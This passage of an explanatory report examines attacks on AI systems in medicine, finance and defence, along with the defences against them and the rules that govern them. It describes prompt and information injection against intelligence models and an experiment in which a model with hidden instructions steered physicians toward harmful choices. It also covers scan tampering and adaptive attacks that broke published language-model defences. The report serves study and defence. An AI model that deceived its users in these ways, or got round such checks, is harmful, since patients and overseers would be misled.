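An intelligence service needs to read what its enemies write, so it cannot keep hostile text away from its models. A captured document could contain an instruction for the model to leave out a particular unit (prompt injection) or a false report of where that unit is (information injection). Spies have long planted false papers for human analysts to find. If analysts share a language model, one such paper might affect every summary that draws on it.

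Agents that can act create a further risk. The US Army wants agents that respond automatically to attacks on its computer networks. One official involved in the project said that if enemies attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). An enemy might also plant false signs of an intrusion so that the agents shut down a healthy part of the network.

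These are reasonable inferences from the medical and financial experiments, but they are not documented military attacks. RAND tested recognition software, and SABER excludes language models, so neither project will show how well a military planning system resists hostile text.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an online summary of a Bloomberg investigation. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, with the help of Maven, which runs on software from the American company Palantir.

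Bloomberg's account relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some headlines went further. Erfan's says the Pentagon blames AI, and that of a French report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike. But both articles present AI as one of several factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

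None of these accounts alleges that anyone tampered with the data or the model. If the problem was an old but genuine picture, a model that could resist every attack in the RAND study might still have made the same mistake. A reliable record of when each image was taken, and a person with time to read it, would have been more useful than that resistance. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who said that AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that people may be unable to keep up with them.

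An independent investigation into the Iran school strike began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July, citing CNN, that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the software proposed the school as a target, gave it a high priority or only displayed a target that people had chosen earlier.

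## Whether the people in charge notice

Suppliers and officials often answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. Dario Amodei said this about the war with Iran, and Doctronic says a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah. Human review protects against manipulation only if the reviewer can tell something is wrong, and several experiments have tested whether doctors can.

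### A model instructed to mislead doctors

The most direct test is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases, with help from a conversational AI model. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, head injuries and similar conditions.

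Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards options that experts agreed were correct and the other towards options they agreed were harmful.

| | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Other decisions | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

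Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 did. Only two physicians suspected that the AI was systematically steering them.

Some physicians probably resisted better than others. The percentages cover 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician across the two conditions, so each physician made about five or six with the misleading model. If each of those had carried an independent 49% chance of harm, only 2% or 3% of physicians would have made no harmful decisions with that model, but 35 of the 225 (16%) made none. Some physicians may also have had easier cases, which could explain part of the difference.

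The experiment assumes that someone, such as a dishonest supplier or an intruder who can rewrite the system prompt, has already turned the assistant against its user. It does not measure how hard that is to do. An attacker who can only hide a sentence in a discharge letter may have much less control over a long conversation.

The comparison is also with physicians using a helpful model, not physicians working alone, so some of the fall in correct decisions may come from losing good advice. This loss is unlikely to explain most of the harm unless specialists working alone would choose a harmful option almost half the time.

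All the cases came from one specialty, and no patient suffered if a physician answered carelessly. In a real intensive-care unit, a nurse, pharmacist or senior colleague might question a dangerous order. But doctors on a real ward are often tired and interrupted, which could make them easier to mislead.

### Scans that deceive the doctor too

The physicians in Barrit's study had reliable information about each patient and could have used it to check the advice. If an attacker alters the scan itself, physicians no longer have reliable information to check the advice against.

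Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tampered with CT scans of the lungs. Their software cut a small cube out of a scan and used a neural network to fill the gap. One network was trained on images of larger nodules and could add a tumour, while another was trained on harmless tissue and could remove one. The team also showed that it could intercept and alter scans on a working hospital's network.

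Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans, 60 of them altered, without knowing about the tampering. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. They reported no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with real tumours removed. On the unaltered scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise in a single scan.

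The team next told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The paper reports two slightly different sets of results for this part. Added tumours still deceived the radiologists in 60% or 70% of cases, and removed tumours in 87% or 90%. The warning helped somewhat with false tumours but hardly at all with missing ones, which are harder to notice. The exact percentages are uncertain because each type of scan appeared only five times.

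A second opinion on the same scan would have helped little, because the radiologists agreed closely with one another. AI was no better as a check. A prize-winning lung-screening model classified all 30 scans with added tumours as cancerous and missed the cancer in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, made similar changes to mammograms. The altered images reversed an AI model's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. The team then showed five breast-imaging radiologists 436 images, half of them altered, and asked whether each image was real. Afterwards, the radiologists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and took the test again with new images.

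| Radiologist's experience | Altered images identified, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training helped two radiologists find more altered images, but one of them also began to reject many more real ones. The least experienced radiologist got worse at finding altered images. The team did not ask for diagnoses, so these figures do not measure how many patients would have been misdiagnosed. The radiologists also saw the images at reduced resolution.

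Even a radiologist who matched the best result in the table would raise mostly false alarms in a hospital, where tampering would be much rarer than in the test. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, a radiologist who identified 71% of altered images and wrongly suspected 6% of real ones would raise about 850 false alarms for every correct one. Colleagues would soon stop taking the warnings seriously, and the radiologist might stop giving them.

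Attackers can now use general-purpose software to make fake images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined X-rays, half of which came from AI image generators. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, seven of the 17 (41%) noticed that some images were AI-made before anyone told them. Once told, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the images in the ChatGPT set, when guessing would have scored 50%. Their years of experience made no difference. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* wrongly gives 41% as the share of fake images that the radiologists identified.

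In a separate test with bone scans, *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* found that four expert readers did no better than chance. Both tests used entirely artificial images. An attacker who put one into a real patient's record would have to match that patient's anatomy and earlier scans, or a doctor who compared them might notice the difference.

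### Why reviewers miss manipulation

Deferring to a good AI system is usually sensible. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a doctor working alone in 85%, there are only two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases:

- The model is right and the doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%
- The doctor is right and the model wrong: 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%

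When the doctor and the model disagree, the model is right 77% of the time, so a doctor who always defers to it will make fewer mistakes overall. But that doctor will also defer in the cases an attacker has chosen, where the model is wrong.

Researchers call excessive deference to a machine *automation bias*. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, unlike in Barrit's experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists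 misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the other half. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss in the three affected cases was about 28 points.

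Doctors may also overlook contrary evidence they already have. OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a Spanish study in which more than 200 physicians decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment. An AI system had wrongly classified the patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment. The physicians often relied on the classification even though data on the patients' recovery contradicted it.

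According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. Manipulated outputs can be especially hard to check because an attacker can make them look ordinary. Unlike a fixed wrong suggestion, Barrit's model could also respond to the physician throughout the conversation.

In many systems, nobody reviews the manipulated case. In RAND's scenario, people check only what the AI flags, so they never see the vehicle it missed. Likewise, a fraud analyst who reviews only blocked payments will never see the stolen payment that got through. Random checks help little if manipulation is rare. If an attacker changes ten decisions and staff recheck a random 2% of all decisions, the chance that they pick at least one of the ten is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and they would still have to recognise that it was wrong.

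Short deadlines make review harder, but extra time may not help a reviewer who is still looking at the same false evidence. The radiologists in Mirsky's study spent about ten minutes on each scan. In Zhou's study, the two slowest radiologists were less accurate overall than the other three.

### Traders, fraud analysts and officers

These experiments tested medical staff, so they are only indirect evidence about people in finance and defence. A trader has some advantages over a radiologist, because a trader may be able to get outside information by phone, as Corpina could during the false White House report. A fraud analyst can ring the customer. But prices fell too fast after the 2013 tweet about the White House for most people to check it by phone.

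An officer who approves targets may have no comparable second source, or no time to consult one. If the officer sees only the satellite image that the AI used, their approval adds little protection against a false image. The pace of the first day's strikes on Iran shows how much review such a campaign would require, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because several teams could have worked in parallel.

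Barrit's design could provide more direct evidence. A bank could have the same analysts review past payments with a sound system and with a manipulated one, and an army could run the same test with officers in an exercise. Counting wrong decisions would be more informative than asking staff whether they feel able to overrule the software.

### When review does help

People reject some bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical-care physicians received imperfect AI advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the AI would have given them the best treatment in 31.8%. A less prescriptive form of advice led physicians to choose the best treatment less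 often, in 42.9% of decisions.

The AI in that experiment was mistaken but not deceptive, which may explain why its users did better than those in Barrit's experiment. The two experiments used different cases and measures, so the size of the difference means little. Still, evidence that doctors can correct an AI's ordinary mistakes does not show that they can resist an AI that an attacker controls.

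Doctors may also rely on AI less in everyday practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from a real trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot and others did not. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But nobody had manipulated the chatbot, and a few harmful suggestions would hardly show up in such a comparison.

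One way to improve review is to give the doctor a second assessment of the AI's answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

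The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the light and how much from the general information about accuracy. The light would be less useful if an attacker had changed the patient's record, because all three models would then check the recommendation against the same false facts.

Explanations are a less dependable aid, because a manipulated model can write a convincing one for a wrong answer. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

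A doctor can instead record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. If the two disagree, the doctor has a reason to investigate even if nothing about the AI seems odd. This should work well against changes to a scan that mislead only the model, but it would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

The CT experiment shows the limit of this approach, because the false scans deceived Mirsky's radiologists even though they made their diagnoses without AI advice. They would have needed other evidence, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists normally have the patient's history and previous images, which can expose a substituted picture. A subtle change is harder to catch, because a tumour that was absent last year could be new. A biopsy or new scan might reveal an added tumour as fake before surgery, but a patient whose tumour was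 erased from the scan may never get another test, because the doctor sees no reason to order one.

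## What defences achieve and whether testing should be compulsory

Doctors and analysts often miss a manipulated result, so the system itself has to provide much of the protection. Developers can make the model harder to fool, check its data and answers, or limit the damage it can do when it is wrong. Each of these measures takes money or time, or reduces accuracy.

### Training a model on attacks

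In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model while they train it. A program takes each training image, searches for the small alteration that makes the model most wrong, and then teaches the model the correct answer for the altered version. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, w, to reduce the average loss on the original images. Adversarial training reduces the average of a worst case:

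the largest value of L(w, x + δ), for any alteration δ no bigger than ε

The program repeats the search for every image in every round of training, which is why the method needs so much computing.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the resulting models on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that RAND also used. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. In April 2026 the leaderboard included these results:

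| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 94.78% | 0% |
| An early adversarially trained model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| The leading model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress, but the leading model still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images, even though the task has only ten categories. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. A hospital with 10,000 scans of a rare disease would struggle to do the same, because its synthetic scans would have to be medically accurate.

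The table shows the leading model only about one percentage point below the normally trained model in ordinary accuracy, which probably understates the loss because the normally trained model is an old one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, under the same attack limit, the adversarially trained models' ordinary accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average gap was 8.5 points. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, and the leading robust model makes about twelve or thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

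The choice of comparison affects whether the defence is worth having. Take Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation, but use the leading model's measured accuracy under attack. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

p × 73.71 > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary images)

The old model in the table is 1.1 points more accurate than the robust model, but the robust model is better once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. It is better than the best ordinary model only above about 7.3%. Few hospitals would expect that proportion of their scans to be altered, though a bank might see a similar proportion of fraud among payments it already considers suspicious.

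Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of alteration that developers include in the training. For example, training a model to withstand small changes to pixels does not teach it to resist false news or instructions hidden in a letter.

### A guarantee against small changes

Adversarial training gives no proof that an untried attack will fail, whereas *certified robustness* does, for alterations up to a stated size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for a method that works with almost any classifier. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, has the model classify each copy, and takes the most common answer.

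Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. If there are only two possible answers, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25:

R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

The proof works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. An alteration of size 0.2 could at worst lower the winning share from 90% to about 68%, which is still a majority. At 0.32, the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

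R limits the total size of an alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 0.32 can change one pixel by 82 of its 255 steps, or 100 pixels by 8 steps each. The imaginary attack at the start of this subject, which turned a healthy scan into a "tumour", changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each. Its size is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2, more than six times what this guarantee covers.

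Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, where the model has to choose among 1,000 categories:

| Size of alteration covered | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The method is also slow. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) ran the model 2,000 times per image to certify its predictions against alterations of size 0.14, and 56% of ImageNet images were both classified correctly and certified. If each run took a twentieth of a second, each image would take 100 seconds.

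Their alternative needs only about 51 runs, one of them for the guarantee itself, but it certifies fewer pictures and provides a weaker guarantee. On average over many inputs, the system will approve an answer changed by an attacker in at most 5% of cases. This limit does not apply to each patient or group of patients separately, so an attacker who can recognise the weak cases could concentrate on them, and all of the failures might then fall on the same people.

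Even the full guarantee covers less than a hospital manager might assume. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that it concerns whether the answer would change, not whether it is right. A model that called every scan healthy would receive a certificate for every scan. An image that somebody has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong diagnosis. The usual certificates do not cover rotated or shifted images, or backdoors. An attacker who can see the certificates may use them to work out where the model is weak. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" if a buyer takes the word "guaranteed" at face value and drops other precautions.

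### Comparing several models

A poisoned model may be detectable because its outputs differ from those of models the attacker did not reach. Abtahi and colleagues propose *ensemble disagreement monitoring*, in which a hospital runs several different models on the same cases and shows its staff where the outputs differ. To check a pneumonia detector, for instance, the hospital could compare the current version with its two previous versions and with other suppliers' products.

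Models often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. Abtahi's team notes that even expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases. The hospital would therefore record how often its models normally disagree and look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients.

Comparing models could take a long time to reveal an attack that concerns a rare disease. In the earlier example of a poisoned lung-cancer model, one scan in ten comes from the targeted group and one in a hundred of those shows early cancer, so 10,000 scans would include 1,000 from the group, ten of them showing cancer. If sound models disagree on 4% of scans, the hospital would expect about 40 disagreements in the group, give or take six. A poisoned model that missed all ten cancers would raise the number to about 50, which could easily be chance. After 40,000 scans, the count would be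 about 200 instead of 160, which is unlikely to be chance. The hospital could find the problem sooner by counting only cases in which an older model reports cancer and the current one does not.

Abtahi and colleagues describe all their proposed arrangements as theoretical. Nobody has measured how many alerts these arrangements would produce, how many would be false, or what running so many models would cost.

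The method also depends on the models having different weaknesses. If every supplier adapted the same poisoned public model, their models might all miss the same cancers. An image designed to fool one model might also fool the others, and an altered medical record would mislead any model that relied on it.

### Provenance and limits outside the model

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the most durable defences rely on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where text came from. A filter that looks for suspicious wording fails when the attacker rewrites the sentence. A rule that accepts changes to a treatment plan only from a doctor's verified account does not depend on wording, but it fails if the attacker steals the account or the doctor is dishonest.

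Records of where training data came from are useful after an attack as well as before one. If a hospital knows who supplied each image and label, it can remove everything a suspect supplied and retrain the model. Without those records, it may have to discard the whole collection. A hospital that builds its own model still needs them, because the insider Abtahi describes could poison that model just as easily, and hospitals usually have fewer security specialists than large model suppliers.

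Other defences assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors can cause. Doctronic's fixed drug list works this way, as do the trading halts in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Suppose a bank caps transfers to new recipients at €500 a day per customer. A thief who controls 30 customers' accounts and fools the fraud model every time can take no more than €15,000 a day. The cap also stops a customer from paying a new builder more than €500 a day, so the bank has to handle exceptions, and a thief may then attack that process.

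An attacker can also work inside a limit, so limits work best when every permitted result is fairly harmless. Abtahi and colleagues praise an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements, because software can reject anatomically impossible results. But a poisoned model that moved each point by a millimetre would pass that check if the results stayed plausible.

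A case study by Elnawawy and colleagues shows why the limits should not all depend on the model's inputs. They attacked a system that predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose, using a known flaw in the Bluetooth link between the glucose meter and the app. They used a published predictor in place of a commercial product's, whose method is secret. False readings made the model mispredict, which could lead such a system to recommend a dangerous dose of insulin. A more robust model might have resisted some of the false readings, but a maximum dose set in the pump would limit any overdose, whatever the readings. It would not help a patient whose false readings led to too little insulin.

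### Why the tester must know the defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states the long-standing security principle that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. The paper assumes that attackers know a defence's instructions and decision rules but have no access to the model's learned parameters. This is a reasonable assumption for a commercial product, since former employees, leaked manuals and customers' experiments can all reveal how a defence works.

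Developers who test only against old attacks have repeatedly overestimated their defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how researchers defeated ten methods of detecting altered images by designing attacks against the signs each one looked for. Of nine defences that one conference had accepted, seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient that ordinary attack programs follow. This did not make the models more robust, and attacks tailored to each defence broke it. *TriShieldRAG* reports a similar failure in its own system, which protects language models that look up documents. An attacker who had read the system's published description could get past its first layer.

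*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reported that over 50 published defences had failed in this way by early 2025. It predicted that outsiders would seldom test language model defences as thoroughly, because attacking large models is expensive. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences for language models, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Most of that team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still hold for researchers outside such companies.

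The RobustBench leaderboard shows smaller corrections. One model withstood 75.28% of the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but further attacks lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another model's figure fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks developed on the model it was built from.

A test can also mislead if its attack software is poor, and a supplier who wants a good score has little reason to look for better software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that any certification based on ineffective attacks may be invalid.

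False alarms matter too, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found that published tests rarely report them. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate activity. If a hospital's AI assistant read 10,000 documents a day and ten contained planted instructions, that defence would catch nine or ten of them but also block about 4,000 genuine documents, and staff would soon switch it off.

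### Why passing is weaker evidence than for a bridge or a drug

Testing an AI system's security differs from testing a bridge or a drug because attackers can study the defences and plan around them. An engineer who loads a bridge with 100 tonnes learns something about every lighter load spread in the same way. The wind may be stronger than expected, but it is not aimed at the weakest bolt. Doctors can apply a drug trial's results to future patients because those patients resemble the ones in the trial, and the disease does not change in response to the results. Antibiotics are a closer comparison because bacteria can evolve resistance to them, though bacteria do so without planning.

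Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, after the test is over. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the success rate for attempts of the same kind is probably below 1%, but it could be higher for kinds of attack the team never considered. A supplier may also update the model a month after the test, or a hospital may connect it to different equipment. Elnawawy's team found that one glucose app works with nine models of continuous monitor and any approved conventional meter, so its maker cannot know exactly which system patients will use.

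Failing a security test is much stronger evidence than passing one, because a single repeatable attack proves that a weakness exists. Testing is therefore a good way to keep bad systems out of use, but it does little to show that the remaining ones are safe.

### The argument over compulsory tests

Supporters of compulsory testing say that the market will not ensure that products are tested. Suppliers pay for security tests, but patients or customers suffer most of the harm if a product isn't tested. Buyers cannot easily tell a robust product from a fragile one with the same accuracy. Elnawawy and colleagues say that manufacturers usually concentrate on accuracy and accidental failures. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, says that clinics and hospitals use AI models without any formal adversarial testing.

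Abtahi correctly argues that ordinary validation cannot detect a backdoor, but adversarial tests may miss it too. Testers who don't know the trigger have to search for it, and it could be any mark on a scan or any phrase in a note. Compulsory tests would be more useful against evasion and prompt injection, where testers can write their own attacks. Requiring suppliers to keep records of their training data might work better against poisoning.

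Opponents of compulsory testing object first to its cost. Eniolade's experiment partly answers this objection, because it shows that a basic audit can cost less than a dollar in computing. AI agents received a written specification for a security audit and had to program the tests, run them on a medical prediction model and report a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 18 of its runs for a total of $12, and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 for $8. GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18 and cost $27.

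But the agents only had to follow the specification. Two of its four parts measured resistance to altered inputs, one of them using the fast gradient sign method. The other two covered privacy and whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate. This does not show that an agent would discover a new attack or test a whole hospital system. Such work takes skilled people, and Kitware's contract for DARPA's SABER programme alone is worth $4 million.

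Delay is a more serious objection to compulsory testing when a system saves lives. Suppose a new stroke program would prevent five serious injuries a month, and testing would delay it by three months. The delay would lead to 15 injuries. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the program has a flaw which testers would find and criminals would otherwise use to injure 200 people. Testing would then prevent four injuries on average, so the delay would do more harm than good. If testing took two weeks, the delay would lead to between two and three injuries, and testing would be worthwhile. If the supplier ran the test while waiting for other approvals, it would add no injuries. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, so a calculation like this can't settle the matter, but it shows that the length of the delay matters as much as the principle.

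The best argument against a compulsory pass mark is that there is no agreed way to test these systems, especially language models, where Rando and colleagues find progress hard to measure. A regulator that chose a test today might make suppliers spend years optimising for the wrong one.

A regulator could require suppliers to state their threat model, pay independent testers who know how the defence works, and publish which attacks succeeded along with the rate of false alarms. Buyers could then decide whether the remaining weaknesses mattered to them. The benefits of this rule seem likely to justify its cost for a system that can injure people before anyone intervenes, particularly since the simplest tests are now so cheap. The case is weaker for a system whose mistakes a bank can refund. Suppliers would reasonably object to publishing an attack before they had fixed the flaw, so the rule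 would need to allow time for repairs.

### What the rules require now

Some existing rules bind companies or officials, while others are advice that a regulator expects them to consider.

| Area | Binding duty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws | FDA guidance recommends security testing, and a January 2025 draft lists data poisoning and evasion among the risks to AI devices |
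| High-risk AI in the EU | Article 15 of the AI Act requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not apply yet | Technical standards will suggest ways to comply |
| Financial firms in the EU | Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required firms that supervisors select to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years | Supervisors also publish expectations about managing models |
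| US banks | General duties to operate safely | Guidance first issued in 2011 asks banks to have independent staff check their models |
| US autonomous weapons | The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt | Separate guides explain how to test AI |

Article 15 comes closest to a duty to resist adversarial manipulation. Suppliers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, but the article does not prescribe a particular attack test or a pass mark. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing of medical devices, even though its general duty covers the attacks they worry about.

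*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including that duty, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the Act does not apply to military AI.

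The American device law concerns cybersecurity in general and does not mention attacks on a model's predictions. The European test for financial firms is serious, but testers may spend their time breaking into a payment network and never try to fool the fraud model.

The Pentagon's directive is unusual in requiring tests against an opponent who adapts, as recommended in the research on failed defences. But it covers weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not apply to software that only finds or recommends targets. The department can also rewrite its directives without a vote in Congress.

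### Utah's acne pilot

Regulators can also let a system into use gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
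2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The Doctronic pilot has a similar plan for prescription renewals. Physicians were to review the first 250 cases, after which the AI would decide without direct human oversight, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The legal and medical scholars it quotes ask whether such a system should also need FDA approval before it reaches patients.

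The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla's safeguards binding for the 12 months of the pilot. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. This is close to the kind of evidence O'Neill recommends. The agreement's cybersecurity clause mainly covers data leaks, but also calls for checks that nobody has tampered with software or information. Those checks would not reveal that a patient had uploaded somebody else's photograph.

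Staged release is a sensible way to find common errors. If the AI chose the wrong treatment for one patient in 20, physicians would expect to see about five mistakes among the first 100 patients, before any of them received the drug. Staged release can miss rare attacks, because they may not occur during the early stages. The table shows the chance that at least one does, if attacks occur at random.

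| How often attacks occur | Among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 patient in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These are the chances that there is something for a physician to find. The physician would still have to recognise it, and the experiments on human review suggest that many would not.

Attackers also choose when to act. One who has read about the pilot can wait until patient 501, when only a weekly sample of cases is checked. Five hundred clean cases would then provide almost no evidence about the risk. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger the attacker is saving for later.

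Acne cream is also an unattractive target, because few people would go to much trouble to obtain it dishonestly and a wrong prescription will rarely cause serious harm. That makes it a good drug to start with, but a year without incidents would be poor evidence for extending the same arrangement to opioids or blood thinners, which attackers have more reason to target.

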